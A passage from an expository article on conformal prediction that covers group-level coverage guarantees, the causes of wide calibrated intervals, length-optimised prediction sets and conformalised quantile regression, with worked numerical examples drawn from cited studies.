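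The coverage of an interval can be easier to get right than its shape. *Coverage and shape of conformal highest-density sets* (2026) studies prediction sets containing the outcomes with the highest estimated density at each input. Under mild conditions, their coverage error shrinks at the rate for estimating an ordinary regression function of the inputs, even if the density estimate never converges to the true density. For one input variable and smoothness β = 1, the standard regression rate is n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as many cases. With ten variables the rate is n^(−1/12), so halving the error takes about 4,000 times as many. This is faster than the rate for estimating the density, but it still slows as the number of inputs grows.

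Smoothness in the outcome differs from smoothness in the input, and *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (2026) gives each its own parameter. In the two-regime example, the normal density is smooth in y on either side of x = 0.8, but the distribution jumps when x crosses 0.8, which violates Lei and Wasserman's assumption. Suppose one of their bins runs from 0.75 to 0.85, with half of its days calm and half volatile. The interval for the bin is ±5.13, which covers almost every calm outcome and 80% of volatile ones. Narrower bins reduce the share of days affected, but volatile days in the bin containing the jump will still have less than 90% coverage.

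A forecaster can't confirm smoothness from the data alone. The two worlds in the impossibility proof differ only by a sudden change at a single input, and no finite data set is enough to distinguish them. The assumption has to come from knowledge of the subject, such as a physical reason why a small change in temperature can't greatly alter the distribution of electricity demand.

### Every group above a minimum size

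Since coverage at every input is too much to guarantee, Barber and colleagues consider the weaker requirement of coverage of at least 1 − α, under every distribution, over every group of inputs with probability at least δ. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, for example, the doctor's statements must be right at least 95% of the time for any group that makes up at least a tenth of the patients. Setting δ = 1 gives marginal coverage, and letting δ shrink to zero gives conditional coverage.

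A forecaster can satisfy this demand with any method that has a marginal guarantee, simply by making the nominal level stricter. Marginal coverage of 1 − αδ is enough. To see this, let G be any group with P(X ∈ G) ≥ δ. The misses inside G are some of all the misses, so

αδ ≥ P(miss) ≥ P(miss and X ∈ G) = P(X ∈ G) × P(miss | X ∈ G) ≥ δ × P(miss | X ∈ G)

Dividing by δ gives P(miss | X ∈ G) ≤ α. In the doctor's case αδ = 0.005, so 99.5% intervals would be enough. If the errors were normal with the same spread for every patient, they would be 43% wider than 95% intervals. A finite interval at 99.5% also needs at least 199 calibration cases, compared with 19 at 95%.

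Intervals can widen much more when the spread varies. In the two-regime example, take α = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, so that the volatile days just qualify as a group. The nominal level becomes 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 98%. A constant-width interval with this coverage almost never misses on calm days, so nearly all of the 2% of misses fall on the volatile fifth of days, where the miss rate is 10%. That requires a half-width of 4 × 1.645 = 6.58, or a total width of 13.2, every day. This is the oracle's interval for volatile days, but it is four times as wide as necessary on calm days.

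Barber and colleagues proved that no essentially better method exists when every individual input value has probability zero. Their proof uses the fact that a method that covers every group of inputs of probability δ must also cover every set of (x, y) pairs of probability δ, including sets chosen by looking at the outcomes.

To see why, suppose we draw an enormous list of cases from the real distribution and define an artificial distribution that picks cases at random from the list. A hundred cases picked from a list of a billion will almost never include a repeat, so they look like a sample from the real distribution. But each input appears on the list only once, with a single outcome. Under the artificial distribution, any selection of cases is therefore also a group of inputs, and the guarantee applies to it.

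Suppose we select the fifth of cases that the method is most likely to miss. With δ = 0.2 and α = 0.1, the method can miss at most 10% of them, which is 2% of all cases. If the intervals hardly depend on which calibration sample was drawn, the remaining cases contain no misses. Guaranteeing 90% coverage on every group of this size therefore requires at least 98% marginal coverage.

The full theorem also allows for intervals that do vary by luck. Let L(p) be the shortest mean width of any intervals with marginal coverage p, computed with full knowledge of the true distribution. The mean width of any method that meets the demand is at least

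the minimum, over c between 0 and 1, of (1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαδ)

At c = 1 this is L(1 − αδ). A smaller c corresponds to a method that uses a stricter level and saves width by sometimes issuing an empty interval. At c = 0.5, for instance, it would issue 99% intervals and replace about one in 19 with the empty set. At c = 0 it is the method that gives either the whole real line or the empty set.

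In the two-regime example, L(0.98) comes from choosing a half-width u for calm days and 4v for volatile days. The mean width is smallest when the density of the outcome at the interval's endpoints is the same in both regimes. Otherwise the forecaster could shorten one interval, lengthen the other and save width at the same coverage. With φ for the standard normal density and Φ for its cumulative distribution function, the condition is φ(u) = φ(v)/4, or u² = v² + 2 ln 4. The miss rate has to be 2%:

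0.8 × 2(1 − Φ(u)) + 0.2 × 2(1 − Φ(v)) = 0.02

The solution is u = 2.54 and v = 1.92, which gives half-widths of 2.54 on calm days and 7.66 on volatile days. The mean width is 0.8 × 5.08 + 0.2 × 15.33 = 7.13. Values of c below 1 give larger results here (7.5 at c = 0.5, for example), so the lower bound is about 7.1.

| Intervals | Calm half-width | Volatile half-width | Calm coverage | Volatile coverage | Mean width |
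| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant width, 90% marginal | 2.82 | 2.82 | 99.5% | 52% | 5.64 |
| Constant width, 98% marginal | 6.58 | 6.58 | over 99.9% | 90% | 13.2 |
| Shortest possible, 98% marginal | 2.54 | 7.66 | 98.9% | 94.5% | 7.1 |
| Oracle, 90% at every input | 1.645 | 6.58 | 90% | 90% | 5.26 |

A good model can come close to the bound in this example. Tibshirani and colleagues show that, among all methods with a marginal guarantee for exchangeable data, the one with the smallest mean width is a conformal method whose score is the inverse of the outcome's conditional density. If a forecaster has learned the two spreads well, split conformal prediction at 98% with this score gives a mean width of about 7.1. Most of the gap between 13.2 and 7.1 is therefore due to the constant-width score.

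No score can close the gap between the lower bound of 7.1 and the oracle's mean width of 5.26. The guarantee itself makes the intervals about 35% wider on average, and it produces coverage the forecaster didn't ask for, 98.9% on calm days and 94.5% on volatile ones. The lower bound rises as the groups get smaller, and at δ = 0.01 it is about 10.3, nearly twice the oracle's mean width. *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (2024) states that a method can always meet this requirement, but only as a trivial corollary of unconditional prediction.

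### Are arbitrary groups too much to ask?

A natural objection is that nobody needs coverage on every possible group. The proof relies on groups such as the patients whose outcomes turned out to be extreme, who are scattered across all ages and symptoms. No doctor could identify such a group before the outcomes were known. Barber and colleagues raise this objection themselves, arguing that a patient would want accurate predictions for similar patients and would not be concerned about arbitrary collections of dissimilar ones.

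The objection is sound, and it leads to workable methods. Lee and Ren describe each option by the weightings of the inputs for which the weighted average miss rate must be at most α. Conditional coverage is equivalent to requiring this for every non-negative weighting. Marginal coverage requires it only for equal weights, and Barber and colleagues require it for every weighting that picks out a group of probability at least δ. A forecaster can choose a smaller family of weightings, such as one for each of a few groups named in advance, and get finite intervals with an exact guarantee.

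Unlike the restricted version, the strong version protects groups that nobody thought to name. Suppose the forecaster in the two-regime example doesn't know where the volatile regime starts and names two groups, X ≤ 0.5 and X > 0.5. The volatile regime starts at 0.8, so 40% of the days in the second group are volatile. A constant-width interval with 90% coverage over that group is ±4.60, which covers nearly all of the calm days and 75% of the volatile ones. That is much better than 52% but still short of 90%, and the forecaster can't tell this from the guarantee.

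A second objection is that the demand covers every distribution, including artificial ones like the billion-case list, in which each input has a single outcome attached. Real distributions are rarely like that. Barber and colleagues leave open whether a method could have a tolerance that depends on the distribution. The δ would be small when the distribution is well behaved and as large as 1, meaning only marginal coverage, when it is not. Such a guarantee would be weaker than the one they ruled out, but might be closer to what a forecaster with ordinary data wants.

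## Why a calibrated interval can be wide

Calibration fixes how often an interval contains the outcome, but the interval can be as wide as that requires. It can be wide because the outcome is noisy, the model is weak, every input gets the same width, data is scarce, or the interval's shape doesn't suit the outcome's distribution. A forecaster can't reduce the noise, but can reduce the width added by the other four.

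### Noise in the outcome

If the noise around the best possible forecast is normal with standard deviation 1, a 90% interval has to be at least 3.29 wide, however good the model is. The minimum rises to 3.92 at 95% and 5.15 at 99%.

The minimum width rises much faster with the coverage level when extreme outcomes are common. Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom is bell-shaped, but its tails are so heavy that its variance is infinite. Its shortest 90% interval is 5.84 wide, and its shortest 99% interval is about 20 wide.

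In *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016) simulated data with this kind of noise, using 500 cases and 490 input variables. Split conformal intervals around a ridge regression averaged 5.89 in width and covered 89.5% of outcomes. Almost all of that width came from the noise, so a better model could not have narrowed the intervals much.

### A weak model

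The calibration step measures the model's errors but can't separate noise from a pattern the model failed to learn. Suppose the outcome is a signal plus noise, where the signal is normal with variance 8 and the noise is normal with standard deviation 1. A model that predicts the signal exactly has errors with standard deviation 1, so its 90% interval is 3.29 wide. A model that always forecasts the average has errors with variance 8 + 1 = 9, or standard deviation 3, so its calibrated 90% interval is 2 × 1.645 × 3 = 9.87 wide.

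Both intervals have 90% marginal coverage, but only the narrow one has 90% coverage at every value of the signal. When the signal is two standard deviations above average, the outcome is centred 5.66 above the average forecast. The wide interval extends only 4.93 above that forecast, so it contains the outcome 24% of the time.

A model has to learn nearly all of the signal to get close to the minimum width. If it explains a fraction r of the signal's variance, the width is 3.29 × √(1 + 8(1 − r)):

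| Share of the signal's variance explained | Width of the 90% interval |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 9.87 |
| 50% | 7.36 |
| 90% | 4.41 |
| 99% | 3.42 |
| 100% | 3.29 |

Lei and colleagues found a gap almost as large in a simulation with normal noise of standard deviation 1, again with 500 cases and 490 input variables. Full conformal intervals averaged 8.05 in width around ordinary linear regression, which overfits badly with so many variables, and 3.35 around ridge regression on the same data. Coverage was 90.3% for both. In further simulations with five types of model, coverage stayed close to 90%, while intervals were wider when the model's test error was larger.

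A forecaster cannot tell from the width alone why an interval is wide. An interval of width 9.87 could come from a perfect model of an outcome whose noise has standard deviation 3, or from a useless model of a much more predictable outcome. The only way to find out is to try better models or inputs.

### One width for every input

Even with a perfect point forecast, constant-width intervals can be too wide when the noise varies. In the two-regime example, the constant interval of ±2.82 is 71% wider than necessary on calm days and less than half as wide as necessary on volatile days.

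In an example from *Distributional conformal prediction* (Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu, 2019), the input X is uniform between 0 and 1, and the outcome is X plus normal noise with standard deviation X. A constant-width interval around the best forecast with 90% marginal coverage is 1.95 wide. Intervals with width proportional to X average 1.645 wide and have 90% coverage at every input. The constant-width interval is 18% wider than their average, but it undercovers when X is close to 1.

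A 2021 revision predicted daily US stock market returns since 1926 from the volatility of the previous 22 trading days. The 90% intervals with nearly constant width covered more than 90% of outcomes in quiet periods but only about half when volatility was high, close to the 52% coverage on volatile days in the artificial example.

Switching from split to full conformal prediction does not solve this because, as Romano and colleagues note, the width of full conformal intervals also varies only slightly with the input when the model is reasonably stable. The forecaster has to change the score, for example to the quantile-based one used in conformalised quantile regression.

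### Too little data

Splitting the data can widen the intervals, as it did with the Boston house prices. Lei and colleagues measured this effect with 100 cases, ten input variables and a correct linear model. The split method, which trained on 50 cases and calibrated on the other 50, gave 90% intervals with a mean width of 3.84. The mean width was 3.53 for full conformal prediction and 3.48 for the textbook linear regression interval. The noise alone accounts for a width of 3.29.

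Most of the gap in width between the split and full methods arises because the split method fits the model to 50 cases instead of 100. With normal inputs, estimating ten coefficients from 50 cases inflates the variance of the forecast errors by about 26%, compared with 11% for 100 cases. This accounts for a difference in width of about 0.2. Much of the rest comes from estimating the 90% quantile of the errors from only 50 scores.

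Lei and colleagues recommend splitting the data only once. If we split it N times and keep only the values that all N intervals contain, each interval needs a nominal level of 1 − 0.1/N to preserve 90% coverage, which makes it wider. They proved that, under fairly general conditions and with enough data, this widening outweighs the gain from combining the intervals.

Another option is the jackknife, which leaves out one case at a time and records the model's error on that case. In the same simulation, its intervals had a mean width of 3.40 and 89.2% coverage, but the method has no coverage guarantee for finite samples.

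With very few calibration cases, rounding also adds width. For 90% coverage with 18 cases, 19 × 0.9 = 17.1 rounds up to 18, so q is the largest score and coverage is 94.7%. With 19 cases, 20 × 0.9 is exactly 18, so q is the second largest score and coverage is 90%. If the errors are standard normal, the extra case reduces the typical width from about 4.2 to about 3.4.

Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Efficiency in Conformalized Regression*, bound how far the split conformal width is from the oracle's. For N training cases and n calibration cases, the expected absolute difference is at most of the order of

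1/√N + 1/(α²N) + 1/√n + e^(−α²n)

The bound holds for intervals based on absolute residuals when the noise is symmetric and has the same spread at every input, and for intervals based on quantiles when the spread varies. Both versions assume that the true quantiles are linear functions of the input and that the outcome has a limited range.

The terms containing α show why very high nominal levels need so much data. Ignoring constants, 1/(α²N) is larger than 1/√N until N reaches 10,000 at a 90% level and 100 million at 99%. In simulations with quantile models and 200 to 20,000 training cases, Yao and colleagues found that the difference shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N when α was small and to 1/√N when α was larger, as the bound predicts. They suggest making the training and calibration sets similar in size when α is not too small for the amount of data.

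### The wrong shape

An interval can have the right coverage at every input and still be longer than necessary. The usual 90% interval is equal-tailed, leaving 5% of outcomes below it and 5% above. This is the shortest 90% interval if the distribution is symmetric with one peak, but generally not if it is skewed.

If a waiting time follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, its density is highest at zero and falls steadily from there. The equal-tailed 90% interval runs from 0.05 to 3.00, but the interval from 0 to 2.30 also contains 90% of outcomes. The equal-tailed interval is 28% longer because it leaves out the most likely values, those below 0.05, and includes less likely ones between 2.30 and 3.00 instead.

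When the density rises to a peak and falls again, the shortest interval has the same density at both ends. If the density were higher at one end, shifting the interval slightly in that direction would gain more probability than it lost at the other end.

Chernozhukov and colleagues used this principle to adjust their intervals for hourly wages, which are strongly skewed. They predicted the wages of 29,217 people in a 2012 US survey from characteristics such as education and experience. The adjustment reduced the mean width of their 90% intervals by 13%, from $34.22 for equal-tailed intervals to $29.61. Coverage varied slightly less between people after the adjustment, so the intervals did not become narrower by covering some people less often.

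If one tail is much heavier than the other, nearly all the misses should fall in the heavier one. *Asymptotic length of conformal prediction intervals under different tail allocations* (2026) studies how to divide α between the tails when the upper tail dominates. Under some conditions on the density, as α shrinks, no valid prediction set of any shape has a substantially smaller expected length than the interval that divides α best.

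When an outcome's distribution has two peaks, even the shortest single interval can be needlessly wide. Suppose the outcome is normal with standard deviation 1 around either −5 or 5, with equal probability. This might describe the change in a share price after a court ruling that could go either way. The shortest single interval with 90% coverage is ±6.28, which is 12.56 wide and includes a middle region where the outcome almost never falls. Two separate intervals, −5 ± 1.645 and 5 ± 1.645, have the same coverage and a total length of 6.58.

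The usual conformity scores cannot produce two separate intervals, however much data the forecaster has. Yao and colleagues point out that the standard methods then converge to a quantile interval that is longer than necessary. The ideal set contains the outcomes with the highest density, but Plassier, Fishkov and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Conformal Prediction with Approximate Conditional Validity*, note that this set is hard to find in practice, even when the distribution is known. They build on a method that draws sample outcomes from a generative model and places a small interval around each, so the combined set can have gaps.

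If a set can take any shape, it can consist of tiny intervals around the past outcomes. Such a set has almost no length and contains all of those outcomes, but it would miss nearly every new one. *Computing High-dimensional Confidence Sets for Arbitrary Distributions* (2025) therefore argues that any provable guarantee of the smallest size requires restricting the problem, such as by limiting the shapes the set can take.

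### Three 90% rules compared

The two-regime example has no skew or second peak, and the model forecasts the average perfectly. With unlimited calibration data, the only remaining choice is how to divide the width between calm and volatile days. The constant interval of ±2.82 and the oracle interval divide it differently, and neither has the smallest mean width, although both have 90% marginal coverage.

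The 98% calculation earlier shows how to find the rule that does. With half-widths of u on calm days and 4v on volatile days, the density of the outcome at the endpoints must again be the same in both regimes, so φ(u) = φ(v)/4, or u² = v² + 2 ln 4. Only the miss rate changes, from 2% to 10%:

0.8 × 2(1 − Φ(u)) + 0.2 × 2(1 − Φ(v)) = 0.10

The solution is u = 1.96 and v = 1.04, and the mean width is 4.79. These intervals are almost the same as the ones used earlier to show that marginal coverage can hide poor coverage on volatile days.

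| Rule | Calm interval | Volatile interval | Density at calm endpoints | Density at volatile endpoints | Calm coverage | Volatile coverage | Mean width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant width | ±2.82 | ±2.82 | 0.007 | 0.078 | 99.5% | 52% | 5.64 |
| Shortest with 90% overall | ±1.96 | ±4.14 | 0.058 | 0.058 | 95% | 70% | 4.79 |
| Oracle, 90% in each regime | ±1.645 | ±6.58 | 0.103 | 0.026 | 90% | 90% | 5.26 |

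The densities show that, under the constant rule, a little extra width adds about ten times as much coverage on volatile days as on calm days. Moving width from calm to volatile days while keeping 90% marginal coverage therefore reduces the mean width and raises coverage on volatile days. Both continue to improve until the densities are equal, at a mean width of 4.79.

Beyond that point the two goals conflict. Raising coverage on volatile days from 70% to 90% increases the mean width from 4.79 to 5.26, or about 10%. The oracle still has a smaller mean width than the constant rule, so a forecaster who starts with constant-width intervals can improve both conditional coverage and mean width. But a forecaster who minimises only the mean width will stop at 70% coverage on volatile days. This is one reason to be wary of judging intervals by their average length, which *Questioning the Coverage-Length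 Metric in Conformal Prediction* (2026) also cautions against.

In *Posterior Conformal Prediction*, Zhang and Candès (2026) predicted violent crime rates in US communities with a random forest. They grouped communities by ranges of a weighted sum of the input variables and searched for the group with the worst coverage. Constant-width 90% intervals covered about 80% of outcomes in the worst group. Their method, which gives more weight to calibration cases whose errors are likely to have a similar distribution to the error of the case being predicted, brought coverage in the worst group close to 90% with intervals of about the same average length. Two competing methods reached similar coverage only with longer intervals.

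The goals conflicted in the wage data. Constant-width intervals around a linear regression had a mean width of $33.84, slightly less than the $34.22 of the equal-tailed intervals that adapted to each person. But the estimated coverage of the constant-width intervals varied much more between people, with a standard deviation of 11.1 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for the adaptive intervals.

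### When a constant width is best

The three rules coincide if the noise has the same distribution at every input, symmetric around zero and less likely to take values farther from zero. Lei and colleagues show that the shortest interval is then the true average outcome at each input plus or minus a constant. It is the shortest interval with 90% coverage at every input and has the smallest mean width of any rule with 90% marginal coverage.

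Under this assumption, they prove that if the fitted model converges as the data grow, even to the wrong function, the width of split conformal intervals approaches the smallest constant width that gives 90% coverage around that model's forecasts. If the model converges to the true average, the intervals approach the oracle's in both width and position, and coverage approaches 90% at almost every input.

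Small errors in the model cost little width. If the density of the absolute noise has a slope of at most M and is at least r near its 90% quantile, imperfect forecasts change the best half-width by at most

(M / 2r) × the mean squared error in estimating the average outcome

In the signal example, a model that explains 99% of the signal's variance has a mean squared estimation error of 0.08, which adds about 4% to the width. Barber and colleagues cite the result as evidence that a marginal guarantee without assumptions about the distribution need not make intervals wider. However, the comparison with the oracle requires the assumption about the noise. In the two-regime example, the model is perfect, but the split conformal width converges to 5.64 rather than 5.26.

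### Optimising the width directly

A prediction set that contains every possible outcome still satisfies a coverage guarantee. *On Volume Minimization in Conformal Regression* (2025) starts from this weakness and poses the optimisation problem of finding the smallest sets that meet the coverage requirement. It notes that most previous research measured set size only in experiments.

Kiyani, Pappas and Hassani (2024), in *Length Optimization in Conformal Prediction*, solve a version of this problem in which the forecaster chooses the coverage requirement. With unlimited data, whatever the requirement, the shortest set for each input contains the outcomes whose density given that input is above some cut-off. If the requirement is marginal coverage, the cut-off is the same for every input, which is why the endpoint densities are equal in the shortest rule above. If the requirement is 90% coverage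 in each of several separate groups, each group has its own cut-off. If the groups are calm and volatile days, the cut-offs are 0.103 and 0.026, and the shortest sets are the oracle intervals.

Their algorithm keeps the forecaster's existing conformity score but replaces the single threshold q with one that depends on the input. It alternates between changing the thresholds to shorten the intervals, given a weight on coverage, and updating that weight. The update raises the weight where coverage is too low and reduces it where coverage is too high.

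Kiyani and colleagues tested the algorithm on 11 real data sets with a 90% target for marginal coverage, scaling the outcomes in each data set by their mean absolute value. With the absolute-residual score, the mean interval width was 2.16 for split conformal prediction and 1.68 for the algorithm. With the score from conformalised quantile regression, the mean width fell from 1.40 to 1.16. Marginal coverage stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 90%. These results do not include coverage for different kinds of input, so the intervals may be narrower partly because they miss more of the hard cases, as in the two-regime example.

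In a separate experiment with simulated data, the target was 90% coverage in each of 20 overlapping groups. The algorithm's coverage was almost exactly 90% in every group, and its mean interval width was close to the best possible. An existing method for group coverage also met the target, but its intervals were about as wide as those from split conformal prediction. Optimisation can therefore still narrow intervals that have to meet conditional coverage requirements.

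The algorithm learns the thresholds from the calibration data, so the rank argument and its exact finite-sample guarantee no longer apply. Kiyani and colleagues prove instead that coverage is close to the target with high probability, and that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and grows with the complexity of the thresholds.

Other methods, such as the one in *Fast Conformal Prediction using Conditional Interquantile Intervals* (2026), aim for the shortest interval with 90% coverage at every input. *Co-optimization for Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2026) adjusts the centre of each interval as well as its width, moving the centre towards the end with the higher density. It keeps the marginal guarantee, and its intervals approach the shortest possible length as the data grow, provided that the underlying estimates converge. *Minimum Volume Conformal Sets for Multivariate Regression*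 (Braun, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to several outcomes at once by training a model to produce the smallest region that covers them.

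## Conformalised quantile regression

Split conformal prediction with absolute residuals puts the same margin around every point forecast. Conformalised quantile regression (CQR) instead forecasts a low and a high quantile for each input, so the model can give a volatile day a wider interval than a calm day before calibration. Calibration then moves both ends of every interval outward or inward by the same constant to bring marginal coverage to 90%.

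### The pinball loss

A model that minimises squared error learns the average outcome for each input. Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced quantile regression in 1978, which makes the model learn a quantile instead by changing the loss function. For a quantile level τ, a forecast ŷ and an outcome y, the pinball loss is

τ(y − ŷ) if y > ŷ, and (1 − τ)(ŷ − y) otherwise

At τ = 0.95, the loss is 0.95 for a forecast one unit too low and only 0.05 for a forecast one unit too high. The best forecast is therefore high enough that outcomes rarely exceed it.

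To find exactly how high, suppose the forecaster raises ŷ by a tiny amount h. If the outcome is above ŷ, which has probability 1 − F(ŷ), the loss falls by τh. If the outcome is below ŷ, which has probability F(ŷ), the loss rises by (1 − τ)h. The expected change is

h × [(1 − τ)F(ŷ) − τ(1 − F(ŷ))] = h × (F(ŷ) − τ)

Raising the forecast ŷ reduces the expected pinball loss while F(ŷ) is below τ and increases it once F(ŷ) is above τ. The loss is therefore lowest where F(ŷ) = τ, which is the definition of the τ quantile. *The Earth Mover's Pinball Loss* (2021) gives the same derivation.

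The training data rarely contain the same input twice, so the model minimises the average pinball loss over all training cases. The function with the lowest expected loss gives the right quantile at every input, but the model has to be flexible enough to represent it. In the two-regime example, a model that ignores X minimises expected loss by predicting the quantiles of all days together, −2.82 and 2.82. Applying CQR to that model gives the constant-width rule. A model that can tell the regimes apart minimises expected loss by predicting the oracle intervals.

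The pinball loss is also fairly flat near its minimum. On calm days, the expected loss at τ = 0.95 is 0.103 for the true quantile of 1.645 and 0.116 for a forecast of 1.2. So a model whose loss is only 13% above the minimum can issue intervals of ±1.2, which miss 23% of outcomes instead of 10%. Steinwart and Christmann (2011), in *Estimating conditional quantiles with the help of the pinball loss*, proved bounds on how far an estimate with nearly minimal loss can be from the true conditional quantile.

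Overfitting makes the estimated quantiles worse, and usually makes the intervals too narrow. In *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025) fitted a linear model of the 90% quantile to 300 cases, using data that followed a linear model. With one input variable, about 10% of new outcomes exceeded the estimated quantile, as they should. The rate was visibly higher with 15 or 30 variables, and more than 20% with 90. The model had fitted patterns in the training data that new outcomes did not share.

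### The algorithm

CQR corrects the estimated quantiles with held-out data. For a nominal level of 1 − α, Romano and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Split the cases into a training set and a calibration set of n cases.
2. On the training set, fit any quantile regression method to get a lower quantile l(x) and an upper quantile u(x), usually at levels α/2 and 1 − α/2.
3. For each calibration case, compute the score E_i = max(l(X_i) − Y_i, Y_i − u(X_i)).
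4. Let q be the k-th smallest score, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.
5. For a new input x, issue the interval [l(x) − q, u(x) + q].

Suppose the model's raw interval for tomorrow's electricity demand is 28 to 34 gigawatts. A demand of 35 would score 1 because it is one gigawatt above the upper end, and a demand of 27.5 would score 0.5. A demand of 30 would score −2 because it is inside the interval, two gigawatts from the nearer end. If q is 0.8, the final interval is 27.2 to 34.8 gigawatts.

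An outcome is in the final interval exactly when its score is at most q, so the rank argument for split conformal prediction applies unchanged. Coverage is at least 1 − α for any quantile model, however poor, as long as the cases are exchangeable. CQR adds a score that lets the interval's width vary with the input, but its guarantee comes directly from ordinary conformal prediction. An anonymous reviewer of the paper by Romano and colleagues for NeurIPS 2019 therefore objected that the method was a direct application of ordinary conformal prediction.

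### Why the score can be negative

The signed score also measures how far inside the raw interval an outcome fell. If the raw intervals contain more than 90% of the calibration outcomes by a clear margin, q is negative and both ends move inwards. A simpler score would be the distance by which an outcome falls outside the interval, with zero for every outcome inside. Its 90% quantile could never be negative, so calibration could widen the intervals but never narrow them.

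In the two-regime example, a model whose half-widths are 2 standard deviations covers 95% of outcomes in both regimes, with a mean width of 6.40. The unsigned score would leave these intervals unchanged, while the signed score gives q = −0.40 and reduces the mean width to 5.59.

Quantile regression forests, which estimate quantiles from an ensemble of decision trees, often produce intervals that are too wide in this way. In Romano and colleagues' experiments, the uncorrected forests covered 92.6% of outcomes at a 90% target. In *Calibrated Conformal Prediction Intervals for Microphysical Process Rates*, Simm, Hoose and Beucler (2026) found a larger excess when they trained models to reproduce six cloud processes from a weather simulation. Their forest's raw intervals for rain evaporation covered 97.9% of outcomes, and CQR reduced that to 90.1%.

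Calibration can also shrink intervals too much. For the rate at which cloud droplets merge into raindrops, intervals from the same kind of forest covered 89.5% of test values before calibration and 86.4% after. Simm and colleagues suggest sampling variability or a mild failure of exchangeability as the cause. A failure of exchangeability is plausible because they calibrated on simulated days from 2022 and tested on days from 2023.

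### The first experiments

In 2019, Romano and colleagues compared CQR with standard split conformal prediction and a locally scaled version. The scaled version divides each residual by σ(x), an estimate of the typical error at that input. It then multiplies the usual quantile of the scaled residuals by σ(x) to get the interval's half-width at x. The scaled version had been the main way to make conformal intervals adapt to the input.

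Their simulation had 2,000 cases with an input between 1 and 5. The outcome was a small random count whose average rose and fell with the input, plus a little noise and, in about 1% of cases, a large outlier. All three methods used random forests.

| Method | Mean length | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Split conformal | 2.91 | 91.4% |
| Locally scaled | 2.86 | 91.7% |
| CQR | 1.99 | 91.1% |

Scaling the residuals barely shortened the intervals here. Outliers distort an estimated average, but they do not seem to be the cause, because the scaled intervals stayed at 2.86 when the median replaced the average. Romano and colleagues attribute CQR's shorter intervals to better estimates of the lower and upper quantiles.

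They also identify a general weakness in the scaled version, which has to estimate σ(x) from the model's errors on its own training data. These are smaller than its errors on new data. A large neural network can fit its training data almost perfectly, and its training errors are then a poor guide to where new errors will be large. The calibration step compensates with a large multiplier, but the intervals adapt less than they could. Quantile models estimate the ends of the interval directly, without using training residuals.

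The main test used eleven public data sets, including ones on medical spending, bike rentals, crime rates and the strength of concrete. The results are averages over 20 random splits of each data set, with the outcomes divided by their mean absolute value.

| Method | Length, neural networks | Coverage | Length, random forests | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard split conformal | 2.16 | 89.92% | 2.24 | 89.99% |
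| Locally scaled | 1.81 | 89.95% | 1.82 | 89.95% |
| CQR | 1.40 | 90.05% | 1.41 | 90.33% |
| Quantile regression, uncorrected | 1.49 | 88.51% | 2.23 | 92.62% |

CQR's intervals were about 35% shorter than the standard ones with either type of model, and CQR beat both conformal alternatives on ten of the eleven data sets. The uncorrected networks trained on all the data, including the half that CQR set aside for calibration, and still gave longer intervals with lower coverage. Romano and colleagues offer two explanations. The signed score shortens intervals where a model covers too much, and CQR can tune the quantile levels it requests from the model because calibration corrects the coverage afterwards.

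Separately fitted quantiles can cross, so that the lower estimate exceeds the upper one. Crossing was rare at the 5% and 95% levels, but removing it shortened the network intervals from 1.40 to 1.35.

These averages show a clear gain in length, but they contain no information about coverage on different kinds of input. The cloud study by Simm and colleagues does, and it gives a different picture of length. Standard split conformal prediction had the shortest intervals on average for all six processes. For the merging of cloud droplets, however, it covered nearly all of the small rates and far fewer than 90% of the large ones, while CQR covered about 90% in every size range. (They grouped cases by the true outcome rather than by the input, so this is only indirect evidence about conditional coverage.)

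### A constant correction for unequal days

CQR's guarantee is still only marginal, because the same threshold q applies to every input. If the model's errors differ between inputs, a single shift cannot correct all of them.

Suppose the model in the two-regime example has learned that volatile days are four times as variable as calm ones, but underestimates both spreads. Its half-widths are 1.2 standard deviations, so the raw intervals are ±1.2 on calm days and ±4.8 on volatile days. They cover 77% of outcomes in each regime. With a large calibration set, q solves

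0.8 × 2(1 − Φ(1.2 + q)) + 0.2 × 2(1 − Φ(1.2 + q/4)) = 0.10

which gives q = 0.55. The final intervals are ±1.75 and ±5.35. The extra 0.55 is more than half a standard deviation on a calm day, but only 0.14 standard deviations on a volatile one. Coverage is now 92% on calm days and 82% on volatile days.

The raw intervals missed the target coverage by the same amount in both regimes. Calibration corrected the average but created a gap of ten percentage points between the regimes. The calibrated intervals are still far better than the constant-width rule, which covers 52% on volatile days. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) reports a similar pattern in simulations where CQR would have exact conditional coverage with unlimited data. With finite data, coverage departed from the target when the test cases were reweighted towards particular inputs. These errors were fairly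 small for linear quantile regression, but could become much larger with more input variables.

The same NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that the constant q also makes every interval from Romano and colleagues' method at least 2q long. In this example the minimum is 1.10, which does little harm when the shortest interval should be 3.29. It would matter if some outcomes were almost perfectly predictable and the model needed a large correction elsewhere.

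### Proportional corrections

An alternative is to stretch each interval in proportion to its own width. Sesia and Candès (2019), in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, study two versions of this idea. The version they call CQR-r divides the score by the width of the raw interval:

E_i = max(l(X_i) − Y_i, Y_i − u(X_i)) / (u(X_i) − l(X_i))

If q is the usual quantile of these scores, each end moves outwards by q times the raw width. CQR-m also estimates the median and scales the adjustment on each side by the distance from the median to that end. Kivaranovic, Johnson and Leeb proposed it independently of Romano and colleagues. Both methods keep the marginal guarantee because they change only the score.

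In the running example, CQR-r gives q = 0.185, which widens every interval by 37%. The half-widths go from 1.2 to 1.645 standard deviations in both regimes, so coverage is 90% in each and the intervals match the oracle's. CQR-m produces the same intervals here.

CQR-r works because the model's error was proportional to the spread. The table also includes two other models, one whose intervals are too wide by the same proportion in both regimes and one whose half-widths are 0.445 too short in both.

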